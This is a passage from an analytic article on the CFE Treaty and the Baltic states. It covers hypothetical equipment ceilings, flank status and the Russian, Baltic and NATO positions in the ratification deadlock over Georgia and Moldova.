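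These allowances are small by the treaty's standards. Norway had a national ceiling of 170 tanks, and Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia had 220 each. Bolving's artillery allowances were more generous. Estonia's 325 pieces would have exceeded the 285 allowed to each of the three Caucasian states.

If Estonia had joined on these terms and bought all 150 tanks it was allowed, its allies could have permanently stationed another 50 there, bringing the total to the country's territorial ceiling of 200. If Estonia had bought none, its allies could have stationed all 200.

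In a crisis, Estonia could have hosted a temporary deployment above its territorial ceiling. A basic deployment, roughly a brigade, could have added up to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 pieces of artillery, for a total of 353 tanks. Estonia and the states that sent the forces would have had to notify the other parties, explain the deployment to the Joint Consultative Group and update their report every two months. The other parties could have sent inspectors to the area.

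In "exceptional circumstances" the limit rose to 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 pieces of artillery above the ceiling, which Lachowski equates with two NATO divisions. Estonia could then have held 659 tanks. When notified of a deployment above the basic level, the Netherlands had to call a conference of all the parties within seven days. The conference would normally last no more than 48 hours, and the host and the sending states would have to explain the deployment. It could not order the forces to leave. Article VII set no maximum length for a temporary deployment, though an exercise that kept a country above its ceiling for more than 42 days automatically became a temporary deployment.

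The territorial ceilings for all three states together come to 650 tanks, rising to a maximum of 1,109 with basic deployments and 2,027 with exceptional ones. Even 2,027 could be exceeded, because equipment in transit and forces on peace operations approved by the United Nations or the OSCE did not count. States outside the treaty had no maximum, and the treaty did not require them to notify or explain anything.

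#### What flank status would have removed

Lachowski suggested that the parties might put the Baltic states, or at least Estonia and Latvia, in the flank area. The adapted agreement no longer formally had a flank zone, but footnotes to its table of territorial ceilings kept the zone's two main restrictions. States with flank status could receive only basic temporary deployments and could raise their territorial ceilings only if another flank state lowered its own.

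With flank status for all three, the maximum would have fallen from 2,027 tanks to 1,109. If only Estonia and Latvia had received it, each could have had up to 353 tanks and Lithuania up to 709, for a total of 1,415. Russia's own sublimit for its flank regions, which covered most of the Leningrad Military District and much of the North Caucasus, was 1,300 tanks. Unless all three Baltic states had flank status, exceptional deployments would have allowed more tanks there than Russia could normally keep in its entire revised flank. But Russia could have based many more just outside its flank regions, for example in Pskov. Lachowski expected the parties to look for a reciprocal solution that would also cover Pskov and the other parts of Russia and Belarus next to the Baltic states.

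The restriction on raising ceilings would have made less difference. Between five-yearly review conferences, an ordinary party could raise its territorial ceiling for tanks by 40 tanks or 20 per cent, whichever was more, but by no more than 150 tanks. Estonia could have gone from 200 to 240 and Lithuania from 250 to 300, as long as another party lowered its ceiling by the same number. With flank status, Estonia could not have obtained the extra 40 from Germany or Poland, but it could have asked Norway or Turkey.

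#### Whether NATO's total would have risen

Under the 1990 treaty, a new member of the Western group would have had to share the group's limit of 20,000 tanks. The adapted agreement set no total for NATO. It required any increase in one state's existing ceilings to be matched by a decrease in another's, but this rule did not apply to a newcomer's first ceilings. By Bolving's figures, the alliance's members could have owned 500 more tanks in the treaty area than before.

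Another 500 tanks would have raised the allies' combined national ceilings by about 2 per cent, from the 22,424 allowed to the 22 treaty parties that belonged to NATO after the 2004 enlargement. Temporary deployments would not have raised the total further, because they let a state exceed its territorial ceiling but did not let the allies own more tanks. If the three Baltic states had filled their own ceilings, the other 1,527 tanks in the maximum of 2,027 would have had to come out of the allies' existing allowances.

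According to Dunay, the negotiators considered a single cap for NATO early in the talks on the adapted agreement but soon dropped the idea. NATO members would have divided the cap again each time the alliance grew, so existing members would have had to give up weapons for every new ally. Dunay thought this could have set them against the candidates.

Lachowski still expected Russia to insist that NATO's overall limits stay the same. The alliance could have agreed and given up little, because its members held far fewer weapons than their ceilings allowed. For instance, if Germany had promised to lower its national ceiling by 500 tanks, the total would not have changed.

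Bolving's territorial ceilings might have been harder to defend. In 1999, 19 countries had set their territorial ceilings for ground equipment equal to their national ones. Both of Poland's ceilings were 1,730 tanks, so it could host allied tanks permanently only if it kept fewer of its own. Russian negotiators could have demanded equal ceilings for the Baltic states too, which on Bolving's national figures would have cut the combined territorial ceiling from 650 tanks to 500. But equal ceilings would have done little to keep allied tanks out, since the Baltic states had almost none of their own and allies could have used the whole allowance.

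### Lachowski's three scenarios

In December 2002, Lachowski set out three ways the negotiations might go. The table compares the "hard-line" scenario, in which Russia tries to force its terms on NATO and the Baltic states, with the "moderate" one, in which the sides compromise.

| Issue | Hard-line | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The Baltic states join the treaty before NATO, under threat of Russian countermeasures | They join the treaty after NATO, or at almost the same time |
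| Allied forces | NATO strengthens its 1997 statement on stationing forces, perhaps as a legal obligation | NATO repeats its political commitment |
| Baltic ceilings | A freeze or drastic cuts that practically demilitarise the three states | Above current holdings and close to the lowest of any existing party, with room for reinforcements |
| Special zone | Much stricter limits than for any other party, including Russia | Possible flank status, with matching limits on neighbouring parts of Russia and Belarus |
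| Bases and other facilities | A promise not to build what large allied forces would need | A right to build, with openness about what is there |
| Aircraft | Limits close to Russia's borders | No separate provision |
| Kaliningrad | No provision | The parties re-examine its status |

In the "optimistic" scenario, Russia would apply the adapted agreement and the political promises of 1999 to the Baltic states largely unchanged, with some adjustment for local conditions. It would also stop treating former Soviet territory as off limits to NATO. Lachowski thought this unlikely even if the Baltic governments joined early as a goodwill gesture.

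Lachowski also considered the hard-line scenario unrealistic, though possible as an opening bid. Its first demand was impossible to meet, because the Baltic states were due to enter NATO in 2004 and could not join a treaty that 30 states had yet to bring into force. The demand made sense only as a way to delay NATO's enlargement, which is how the Baltic governments understood it.

Lachowski recommended the moderate scenario, and NATO had already carried out part of it. In October 2002 the United States, speaking for the alliance in the Joint Consultative Group, said that the 1997 commitments on stationing forces applied to all current and future members. Also as in that scenario, the Baltic states joined NATO in March 2004 while the adapted agreement was still waiting for ratifications. The parties never negotiated the Baltic states' ceilings, their flank status or the future of Kaliningrad.

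## Russia's case against an unlimited zone on its border

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania owned almost no heavy weapons when they joined NATO in March 2004. Russia objected mainly to the allied forces they could host, which would be free of the CFE Treaty's limits and inspections while Russian forces across the border remained subject to them.

### Why Russia wanted limits

Anin and Ayumov (2011), in *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, set out the Russian argument in detail for the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute. They start from the treaty's purpose of removing the imbalances that make a surprise attack or a large offensive possible. They argue that too many weapons in the hands of one alliance, or on its members' land, defeat that purpose, so arms control should adjust to preserve the balance when an alliance takes in new members.

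NATO governments could reply that their members held far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed. Anin and Ayumov answer that holdings fluctuate and that "only the allowed ceilings can be viewed as a security guarantee". Ceilings matter to military planners because they have to prepare for the worst case. Under the adapted agreement, Poland could have had 1,730 tanks on its territory and another 459 in an exceptional temporary deployment, for a maximum of 2,189, excluding tanks in transit or on peace operations. Lithuania had no such limit because it was outside the treaty.

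The argument also depends on the assumption that intentions can change faster than treaties. The parties negotiated the adapted agreement from 1997 to 1999, and when Anin and Ayumov wrote, it had been awaiting ratification for more than 11 years. A new American administration could decide to send a division to Estonia and get it there in far less time. NATO had said in 1997 that it would not permanently station substantial combat forces in new member states, but this was a political promise that set no numerical limit.

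Russians also complained that the limits were one-sided. Russia had a ceiling on its ground equipment in most of the Leningrad Military District, and in 1999 it had also promised restraint in Kaliningrad and Pskov. In April 2007 President Vladimir Putin told parliament that the treaty now did nothing except restrict where Russia could put forces on its own territory, according to World Politics Review's *Extraordinary Conference Fails to Achieve Agreement on CFE Treaty Dispute*. Anin and Ayumov write that Russia had removed more than a thousand weapons from the areas next to the Baltic states, and that it could continue to show restraint only if the balance of 1999 returned, preferably through similar restraint on Baltic territory. They also claim, without giving figures, that the number of weapons in the region had risen massively.

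Russia concluded that the Baltic states should accept limits before they joined NATO, or at the latest when they joined. This timing made sense as a bargaining position, because a candidate might agree to low ceilings to ease its entry into the alliance but would have less reason to once it had NATO's protection.

### From a "black hole" to "grey areas"

According to Lachowski, Moscow saw the Baltic states until 1997 as an annoyance rather than an arms control problem, mostly because of disputes over their Russian minorities. It then offered them military confidence-building measures on land and at sea if they stayed out of NATO. Until 2001 it maintained that their membership was unacceptable and would have grave consequences. By 2002 it had reluctantly accepted that they would join, and its demands shifted to the limits they should accept.

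Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, said on 18 July 2002 that Russia's reaction would depend on whether NATO built airfields in the three countries, held large-scale training there and flew military aircraft 200 kilometres from St Petersburg. On 29 July he said that Russia "feels no fear" of NATO in the Baltic region, but warned of a "legal black hole" along the border where the alliance could deploy forces. He added that Russia would not respond by building up its forces in Kaliningrad.

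The same day, Vladislav Chernov, Russia's chief delegate to the Joint Consultative Group, made a more specific request. He wanted the Baltic states to join the adapted agreement and, until it entered into force, "to show restraint towards accumulating conventional weapons and deploying foreign troops" (quoted in Lachowski 2003, *Conventional arms control in Europe*). Other Russian officials and members of parliament went further and insisted that treaty limits apply before the three countries entered NATO. No legal procedure existed for this, but governments could promise restraint without a treaty.

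Russia had made similar demands during NATO's previous enlargement, with some success. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined the alliance in March 1999, and that same month the parties reached the political understanding that became the basis for the adapted agreement. The three new allies and Slovakia also promised to lower their territorial ceilings. But these countries, unlike the Baltic states, already had ceilings to negotiate over.

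When NATO invited the Baltic states to join in November 2002, Ivanov said that Russia was "absolutely calm" and that the matter was none of its business. By 5 February 2004 the tone was much sharper. According to Interfax's *Russian defense minister to attend Munich security conference*, a senior defence ministry official complained that day of "gray zones" and said that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia could legally host a major NATO base at any time. Slovakia was evidently a slip for Slovenia, since Slovakia was a party to the treaty.

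Ivanov spoke at the Munich conference two days later. RFE/RL's *Russia* (2004) reports him as saying that admitting seven new members, four of them outside the treaty, made its system of limits "imperfect, under-efficient and cut off from reality". According to Arms Control Today's *Russia, NATO at Loggerheads Over Military Bases*, he warned that the treaty could be discarded and compared its prospects with the fate of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States had left in 2002. He also implied that Russia might reverse its force reductions in the north-west and in Kaliningrad, although in 2002 he had ruled out a build-up in Kaliningrad.

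Ivanov's one practical proposal was for Russian personnel to monitor any new NATO bases permanently. Monitors could have told Moscow what was in the Baltic states even if the adapted agreement did not enter into force, but they would not have limited the number of weapons there.

Other parts of the speech had little to do with the missing limits. Ivanov asked what new NATO facilities in Poland and the Baltic states had to do with fighting terrorism. Poland was not a grey zone, since it belonged to the treaty and accepted weapons limits and regular inspections. Ivanov also said that NATO was entering a zone of Russia's vital interests. Had the Baltic states joined the treaty, that would have answered the complaint about uncounted weapons but not the objection to NATO's presence near Russia. Russian officials often voiced the two together.

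### What the State Duma expected of new members

The 30 parties to the CFE Treaty had signed an adapted version at an OSCE summit, and Russia deposited its ratification with the Netherlands on 6 December 2004. It attached a statement in which the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, accused NATO members of inventing pretexts to delay their own ratifications. The Duma named Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as the main "grey areas" outside the treaty and warned that further delay could put both arms control and Russia's improving relations with NATO in question.

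By then the three states had been in the alliance for eight months. The Duma no longer asked for limits to come first, and proposed instead that the Joint Consultative Group negotiate terms of accession as soon as possible after the adapted agreement entered into force. But it listed the obligations it expected, which went beyond the ordinary rules:

- Existing parties that had joined an alliance since November 1999, which in practice meant Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia, would lower their territorial ceilings and not raise them again.
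- States that acceded to the treaty would accept additional commitments on the level of forces on their territory, on changing that level and on temporarily exceeding it.

The Duma gave no numbers, but the ceilings Bolving had proposed show what its second demand could have meant for Estonia. Without exceptional deployments, the maximum number of tanks allowed in Estonia during a crisis would have fallen from 659 to 353, as under flank status. Without any temporary deployments, the maximum would have been 200, or less if Russia had also obtained a lower ceiling.

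The statement did not change the agreement, and the Dutch treaty record shows no objection to the statement from other governments. But it mattered because the Duma was in effect announcing Russia's terms for lifting its veto over new members.

The Duma also listed "exceptional circumstances" in which Russia might take measures affecting the treaty, including any breach of NATO's 1997 commitments and any deployment that "radically alters the balance of forces" between Russia and another state or group of states. Unlike the build-up clause in the 1990 treaty, this wording also covered states outside the treaty, so it would have applied if Estonia had bought a large tank force of its own. The Duma made Russia's restraint "in certain regions" conditional on the other parties moving quickly to ratify. After 2004, even the promises about Kaliningrad and Pskov therefore depended on a ratification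 process that the NATO members had stopped.

### The list of March 2007

The Russian delegation presented its complaints to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna on 27 March 2007 as the result of a "comprehensive analysis". Lachowski (2008), in *Conventional arms control*, summarises the list:

1. New NATO members still counted in the Eastern group, which Russia called an absurdity. It proposed moving them to the Western group.
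2. Since Bulgaria and Romania had joined NATO, the Western group had greatly exceeded its limits in the flank zone. American plans to deploy forces in the two countries would make this worse, and Russia asked the United States for a legal justification.
3. The Baltic states should join the existing treaty as a gesture of goodwill.
4. NATO should explain what it meant by "full implementation" of the Istanbul commitments and by "substantial combat forces".

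Russia reserved the right to add further requests.

Chernov had asked the Baltic states to join the adapted agreement. In its third item, the delegation instead wanted them to join the 1990 treaty, which was already in force. This would have avoided the wait for NATO's ratifications, but it seemed impossible because the 1990 text had no accession clause.

Anin and Ayumov argue that the 1990 CFE Treaty was open to the Baltic states. They cite letters in which the US State Department told the Senate during ratification that the three states could join without any change to the text. They also question whether excluding them in 1991 was legitimate, because the parties never amended the treaty, which still mentions the Baltic Military District.

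The second of these points is weak. The Soviet Union and the other signatories accepted the October 1991 statement, and the treaty defines its area as the territory of its parties, which did not include the Baltic states. The point about accession is more persuasive. If the parties could remove Baltic territory through an agreed statement in a single session, they could perhaps have restored it the same way. But Estonia would still have needed a place in one of the two groups, and Russia and NATO could not agree even on where Poland and Bulgaria belonged.

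### Which group the new allies counted in

Russia argued that the weapons of the six new allies in the Eastern group now served NATO and should count towards the Western group's totals. The table shows how this would have changed the totals for tanks. It adds up January 2003 figures for individual countries from Lachowski's yearbook chapter of that year. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia had not yet joined the alliance at that time. The tanks held may include some in storage, which did not count towards the flank limit.

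| | Western group's limit | Tanks allowed to these countries | Tanks held |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 older NATO members | 20,000 | 19,142 | 11,488 |
| The same 16 and the six from the Eastern group | 20,000 | 25,992 | 16,683 |
| Flank zone: Greece, Norway and Turkey | 4,700 | 4,700 | 4,205 |
| Flank zone with Bulgaria and Romania added | 4,700 | 7,550 | 6,937 |

For Europe as a whole, Russia's complaint was valid only for the equipment the allies were allowed to have. The 22 allies were entitled to almost 6,000 more tanks than the Western limit, a figure that Anin and Ayumov also give, but they held over 3,000 fewer than the limit. This was a problem only if one accepts that only ceilings count. In the flank zone, both the allies' entitlements and their holdings exceeded the limit once Bulgaria and Romania were counted as Western.

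Mikhail Ulyanov, then Russia's representative in the Joint Consultative Group, gave NATO officials more recent flank figures on 16 May 2007. A leaked cable from the US Mission to NATO, *May 16 NRC(ACE): Russia Explains CFE Moratorium* (2007), records the meeting. Ulyanov put the excess at 1,254 tanks, 2,691 armoured combat vehicles and 1,590 pieces of artillery, and said that NATO's flank forces were 11 times as large as Russia's.

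The United States had given its legal reply in Vienna eight days earlier. According to Lachowski, it mainly argued that the treaty did not prohibit a member of one group from stationing forces in a country of the other, provided that the host consented and the forces stayed within the group limits. The only restriction was in Article V, which allowed temporary deployments in the flank zone only on the territory of a state in the same group. The treaty would therefore have permitted an American tank in Bulgaria, as a Western tank on the territory of an Eastern state. According to the cable, Bulgaria and Romania had not changed groups by joining NATO, and only an amendment to the treaty could have moved them.

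The treaty's wording gave Russia some support, but the Americans had the better legal argument. Article II describes the Western group as the parties that "signed or acceded to" the Brussels treaty of 1948 or the Washington treaty of 1949, which founded NATO. Bulgaria acceded to the Washington treaty in 2004 and so fits the description. But the same article also lists each group's members, and it puts Bulgaria in the other group. In its list of March 2007, Russia itself asked for the new allies to be moved to the Western group, which suggests that they had not already moved in law.

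Ulyanov's political point was harder to answer. He conceded that Bulgaria and Romania might appear in the Eastern group on paper, but said their forces were in fact part of NATO's. The Bulgarian representative did not dispute this, but asked what would happen to Bulgaria's Eastern entitlement if it changed groups, and whether Russia meant to take that entitlement for use in the flank zone.

The adapted agreement would have removed the legal dispute, because it abolished the groups. Ulyanov himself said that NATO would not be in violation under the new rules. Russia might still have been dissatisfied with them. Anin and Ayumov wanted NATO to lower its combined ceilings, and where necessary its actual holdings, to make up for its enlargement. The adapted agreement did not require this.

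It is also uncertain how much the Baltic gap mattered to Russian negotiators compared with their other complaints. At the end of the May meeting, Ulyanov told the NATO delegations that Russia mainly wanted them to ratify the adapted agreement. The American diplomats then asked him privately what he personally thought Moscow wanted. According to their cable, he named three things: understanding for Russia's position on the flank limits, a definition of substantial combat forces, and a commitment to no new NATO bases. He did not mention Baltic accession. The cable is one side's record of a private conversation, and a ban on new bases would have covered much of what worried Russia about the Baltic states. But the ban would have applied equally to Poland and Romania, which the treaty already limited.

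### Disagreement among Russian experts

Some Russian analysts accepted that the Baltic states should have limits but saw no reason to give up the treaty because they had none. One was Alexander Khramchikhin of the Institute of Political and Military Analysis in Moscow, who argued in *Revising The CFE Treaties To Counter ABM Doctrinal Changes*, a May 2007 commentary for the state news agency RIA Novosti, that NATO posed no threat to Russia. He wrote that the United States had cut its army in Europe from four divisions in the late 1980s to two, and both were in Iraq. Its new facilities in Eastern Europe would house only small numbers of support staff. It could send larger forces there, but not quickly enough for a surprise attack.

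This last point bears on the fear that NATO's plans could change faster than a treaty. Negotiating new limits might take years, but Russia could respond without a treaty by moving its own forces while NATO was still bringing in a large contingent. Khramchikhin also thought that leaving the treaty would help Washington by uniting NATO against a "new threat from the East".

Khramchikhin wanted a fixed ceiling for each alliance, which its members would divide again whenever a country joined or left. NATO's ceiling would have covered the Baltic states and Slovenia. In his first version, it would have equaled that of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance whose members in the treaty were Russia, Belarus, Armenia and Kazakhstan. The adapted agreement allowed these four countries 8,420 tanks in all, about half of what the 22 NATO members held in January 2003. In his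 second version, NATO could have had perhaps one and a half times as many weapons as Russia, or 9,525 tanks based on Russia's ceiling in the adapted agreement. He proposed lower quotas for everyone and believed that the sides would lose only obsolete weapons, but NATO would still have had to scrap thousands of tanks. The negotiators of the adapted agreement had also already dropped the idea of a single cap for the alliance.

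After Russia suspended the treaty, Oznobishchev (2008), in *The Facts Of CFE Part One*, presented the move as a decision to get tough that could work only if other countries listened. Andrei Zagorsky, a professor at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, disagreed in an article written around the beginning of 2010. He pointed out that the 22 NATO members in the treaty had about 30 per cent fewer tanks and almost 40 per cent fewer combat aircraft than the treaty allowed the 16 older members alone. The entry of the Baltic states and Slovenia had not changed this, because their own forces were small enough to ignore. He thought the open question was how many foreign forces they might host, and noted that the new members had said they were ready to negotiate about it.

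Zagorsky's main objection was that the suspension defeated its own purpose. The treaty and its adapted version were the only legal instruments that limited American and NATO deployments in Europe, including those in new member states. If Russia's leaders doubted NATO's intentions, he wrote, they had all the more reason to keep these instruments. This is a strong reply to the official case because it starts from the same premise, that only ceilings guarantee security. Anyone who believes this should be reluctant to give up existing ceilings, even if those ceilings don't cover three countries.

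Zagorsky suggested a separate arrangement that would not have to wait for the adapted agreement. Russia and NATO would both promise to observe the 1999 ceilings and agree on national and territorial ceilings for the new allies that had none, with data exchange and inspections. NATO would repeat its promise on substantial combat forces, Russia would make the same promise for Kaliningrad and Pskov, and the two sides would define "substantial combat forces". He expected resistance from some NATO members, especially those outside the treaty.

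Anin and Ayumov stayed closer to the official position, and their proposals show its main inconsistency. They wanted the Baltic states to accept flank status, with its tighter rules on reinforcements, but they wanted Russia's own flank limits removed because they considered them obsolete and discriminatory and thought they hindered the fight against terrorism. They cite a May 2008 proposal by General Yury Baluyevsky, chief of the Russian general staff, to extend the flank zone to all Russian territory in the treaty area. Russia would then have been a flank state like Turkey, but it could have moved its forces freely within the enlarged zone.

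The adapted agreement allowed Russia 1,300 tanks in its flank regions, out of 6,350 in the whole treaty area. Under Baluyevsky's proposal, it could have moved all 6,350 into the Leningrad Military District. If heavy concentrations near borders are dangerous, as Russia assumes, they also endanger Estonia. Estonia would have had to accept stricter limits than most of Europe while Russia could mass its tanks across the border.

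## The Baltic and NATO case for waiting

The Baltic governments told Russia that they would apply to join the adapted treaty once it was in force, and that until then they had nothing to sign. They also refused to make joining the treaty a condition of entering NATO. The alliance supported them on both points. Its members would not ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept its promises to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova.

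### Why the Baltic governments would not join first

In January 2002 Russian officials warned that Moscow would no longer feel bound by the treaty if the Baltic states entered NATO without joining it. *Balts reject Russian NATO demand* (Coleman, 2002) reports that the three Baltic presidents met on 15 January and rejected any link between NATO membership and the treaty. Valdas Adamkus of Lithuania, who was about to visit Washington to argue for NATO membership, said, "I don't connect these two issues."

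Their simplest argument was that neither version of the treaty was open to them yet. Sergei Ivanov pressed his Lithuanian counterpart, Linas Linkevicius, on the matter in July 2002, and the following month Linkevicius told RFE/RL (2002) that new members technically could not join even if they wanted to.

The order of events that Russia demanded raised a more serious problem. If NATO had agreed to admit Estonia only after Estonia joined the treaty, Russia could have kept it out of NATO indefinitely by doing nothing, because Estonia could not join the treaty until Russia had ratified it and then consented to Estonia's joining. This was a realistic worry in August 2002, when the State Duma was refusing to ratify until the Baltic states agreed to sign, according to RFE/RL.

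The Baltic governments could also cite the preamble of the adapted agreement, in which the parties recognise their right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance". The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had also joined NATO in March 1999 without having to wait for the new limits, which the parties signed eight months later.

Lachowski attributes the uncompromising Baltic tone partly to bargaining tactics and partly to distrust of the NATO–Russia Council, a consultative body set up in May 2002. In 1999 Poland had suspected Russia and the older allies of making a deal at the new members' expense. Estonia and Latvia had similar grounds for suspicion after the 1996 Pskov decision.

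The military argument for waiting concerned reinforcements. According to figures Lachowski collected for 2001 and 2002, the three states together had three tanks, 76 armoured combat vehicles and 114 pieces of artillery. Russia had 1,131 tanks, 968 armoured combat vehicles and 1,035 pieces of artillery in the Leningrad Military District and Kaliningrad, on either side of them. In a war, the Baltic states would have depended on allied forces arriving by sea or across Lithuania's short border with Poland. Low ceilings accepted to please Russia would have restricted those allies too, and would have been hard to raise later.

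Russian analysts argued that military planners must go by the forces a treaty allows the other side, whatever it actually has. By that reasoning, Lithuania had good cause to fear Russian forces in Kaliningrad. Lachowski puts Russia's entitlement there at some 15,000 heavy ground weapons, against about 2,000 that it kept there. Only a political promise of restraint committed Russia to staying below its entitlement.

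But the adapted treaty allowed temporary deployments of reinforcements, so the need for them was mainly a reason to bargain hard over terms. It did not justify staying outside the treaty permanently, and none of the three governments claimed that it did.

### What each government promised

The table gives the main Baltic statements from Lachowski and Dunay, with Linkevicius's from RFE/RL.

| Date | Speaker | Position |
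|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | Valdas Adamkus, president of Lithuania | Lithuania is considering accession, if the terms are in its national interests |
| Spring 2002 | Siim Kallas, prime minister of Estonia | Estonia intends to join once the treaty is open, and will need to consult its NATO allies on the practical side |
| 31 July 2002 | An Estonian foreign ministry official | Estonia is "seriously considering" joining, but the move is not on the agenda; it will decide on the basis of national interests |
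| August 2002 | Linas Linkevicius, defence minister of Lithuania | Lithuania plans to join once it is clear that this will not endanger its national interests |
| 20 August 2002 | Andris Berzins, prime minister of Latvia | Once in NATO, Latvia "shall simply be obliged to join this treaty" |
| September 2002 | Adamkus | Lithuania will seek to join when the treaty is in force and open to all European democracies |
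| By October 2002 | Indulis Berzins, foreign minister of Latvia | Latvia has never refused to accede |
| November 2002 | Antanas Valionis, foreign minister of Lithuania | Lithuania will join so long as this does not harm its national interests |

Berzins, the Latvian prime minister, went furthest by describing accession to the treaty as an obligation. Dunay nevertheless places Latvia close to Estonia among the more cautious governments. Latvia coordinated its policy with the United States and tried not to commit itself too early. Berzins may have been describing what NATO would expect of Latvia more than what Latvia wanted.

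Dunay considers Lithuania the most willing of the three to placate Russia. It had the smallest Russian minority, which kept its politicians' language calmer, and it lay across the route between Kaliningrad and the rest of Russia. Estonia was the most reserved, and its officials answered Russian pressure by pointing out that the treaty was closed. Dunay considers these differences tactical. By the end of 2002, all three countries and Slovenia had said they were ready to join when the adapted agreement entered into force.

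For a time this satisfied Russia. On 22 November 2002, the day after the Prague summit, NATO's and Russia's foreign ministers jointly welcomed the four countries' stated intention to apply. A month later the Duma passed a statement, with 289 votes in favour, acknowledging that some of the future members wanted to join the treaty. It now complained that the United States and Turkey were "artificially delaying" ratification.

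After the Baltic states entered NATO, their representatives mostly offered reassurance. In early April 2004, at the NATO–Russia Council's first meeting with the new members, ministers reaffirmed their adherence to the treaty and recalled NATO's position on political assurances of restraint (NATO, 2004). In June, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that Baltic airfields and ports were being modernised without explanation to Moscow. *Baltics busy at inaugural NATO summit* (The Baltic Times, 2004) reports that his Latvian counterpart, Rihards Piks, replied that Latvia had repeatedly urged Russia to use the OSCE's arrangements for military openness. Those arrangements would give Russia information, but limits would have to wait for the treaty.

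### The Istanbul commitments

Russia made the Istanbul commitments in November 1999, at the OSCE summit where the 30 parties signed the adapted agreement. In Georgia, it promised to cut its treaty-limited equipment to the size of a basic temporary deployment, roughly a brigade, by the end of 2000. It also promised to close its bases at Vaziani and Gudauta by 1 July 2001 and to agree with Georgia during 2000 on how long it could keep two others, at Batumi and Akhalkalaki. In Moldova, it promised to remove or destroy its treaty-limited equipment by the end of 2001 and to withdraw all its forces by the end of 2002. The promises were politically but not legally binding.

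Russia largely kept its promises on weapons limited by the treaty. According to Dunay, it made its cuts in Georgia on time, withdrawing 375 items and destroying 116, and handed over the Vaziani base by the deadline. It finished removing its treaty-limited equipment from Moldova in November 2001, ahead of schedule.

Russia did much less about troops, ammunition and the other bases. It kept Gudauta, in the separatist region of Abkhazia, and refused to let British inspectors in. RFE/RL (2004) reported that Russia wanted 14 years to leave Batumi and Akhalkalaki, while Georgia thought three were enough. In March 2004, about 1,300 Russian troops and 22,000 tonnes of ammunition were still in Moldova's separatist region of Transnistria, after Russia had missed the original deadline and two later ones.

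### How NATO's condition changed

NATO's members held that admitting a country to the alliance and limiting its weapons were separate matters. They offered Russia reassurances about enlargement, such as the 1997 statement on stationing forces, but would not make membership or its timing depend on arms control. They did attach a condition to ratifying the adapted agreement, and over five years its emphasis moved from Chechnya to Georgia and Moldova.

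In late 1999 Russia was fighting in Chechnya and had far exceeded its flank limits. That October it reported 3,534 armoured combat vehicles in its flank regions, while the agreement it was about to sign allowed 2,140. NATO ministers said in December that the agreement could enter into force only if all parties complied with the treaty's limits. President Bill Clinton had asked, more narrowly, that Russia reduce its forces in the North Caucasus to the flank levels.

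The ministers widened the condition at Florence in May 2000 by asking for compliance "consistent with the commitments contained in the CFE Final Act". The Final Act, the political document that accompanied the adapted agreement, contained Russia's promises about its weapons in Georgia and Moldova. Later communiqués called for "full" compliance, which Lachowski reads as covering the remaining political promises as well.

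By December 2001 Russia reported 2,044 armoured combat vehicles in its flank regions and was also below its limits for tanks and artillery. At Prague in November 2002, NATO leaders welcomed these reductions and urged Russia to fulfil its outstanding commitments on Georgia and Moldova. The British minister Mike O'Brien told Parliament the following April that this would "create the conditions" for ratification (Hansard, 2003). A week before the Baltic states joined NATO, another minister, Bill Rammell, named only Georgia and Moldova as obstacles. He said in a written answer that the allies intended to ratify once Russia had met those commitments, and that Britain hoped the Baltic states and Slovenia would then join the treaty as soon as they could (Hansard, 2004).

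Alexander Yakovenko, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesman, complained in January 2003 that NATO countries had forgotten about the flank levels when that "pretext" stopped working and had put forward Georgia and Moldova instead. Russia had reason to complain that the condition grew, since the emphasis did shift just when Russia had met the earlier demand. But the issue of Georgia and Moldova was not new, because NATO had referred to the Final Act in May 2000, some 19 months before Russia reported that it was within its flank limits.

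### The deadlock

By 2004 each government was waiting for another to act. Russia wanted limits on allied forces in the Baltic states. The Baltic states could accept limits only once the adapted treaty was in force, which required NATO members to ratify it. NATO members were waiting to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia said its withdrawal depended on settling the conflicts there.

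The delay hurt Russia most, since it remained under the old flank rules while no treaty limits applied to the forces that NATO might send to Estonia. The Baltic states had NATO's protection and were under no treaty limits themselves. The older allies still had the data and inspections provided by the 1990 treaty. Georgia and Moldova benefited from the linkage because it gave Russia a reason to withdraw its troops from their territory.

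### Could Russia have closed the gap itself?

Dunay writes that Russia had "tied its own hands" by not fulfilling its promises. Moscow blamed the separatist authorities in Transnistria for obstructing the withdrawal, but Wade Boese of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, told RFE/RL that Russia could probably resolve the problems in Georgia and Moldova if it really wanted to.

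The pace of the withdrawals supports Boese. Three trainloads of equipment left Moldova just before the Istanbul summit, and another left in time for an OSCE ministerial meeting a year later. This suggests that Moscow could overcome local obstruction when it had a diplomatic reason to. In March 2004 an OSCE spokesman estimated that the remaining ammunition could leave in about five months if nothing held it up. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Confronts the West over CFE Treaty at OSCE* reported that by May 2007 Russia was also leaving its bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki, which were due to close within about a year. Russia had once requested 14 years.

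Boese suggested that Russia might still hold back because it lacked money to house returning troops, its officers resented another retreat, and it feared that American or NATO forces would replace its own. These motives are understandable, but they imply that Moscow valued its position in Georgia and Moldova more than limits on the Baltic states.

#### Was the linkage artificial?

Russia replied that it owed nothing more under the treaty. In November 2002 its delegation in Vienna said that it had fully met its commitments on Georgia and Moldova, and condemned NATO's "artificial linkage" of ratification to promises that had "nothing to do with the CFE Treaty". Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference* reports that in 2006 Russian diplomats conceded that some commitments were unfinished but still denied that these were directly relevant to the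 treaty.

Russia had a fair point on the text alone. The preamble to the adapted agreement takes note of the Final Act and the political commitments mentioned in it, but no article makes ratification depend on those commitments. NATO's members were free to set their own conditions for ratifying, but they could not claim that the agreement imposed this one.

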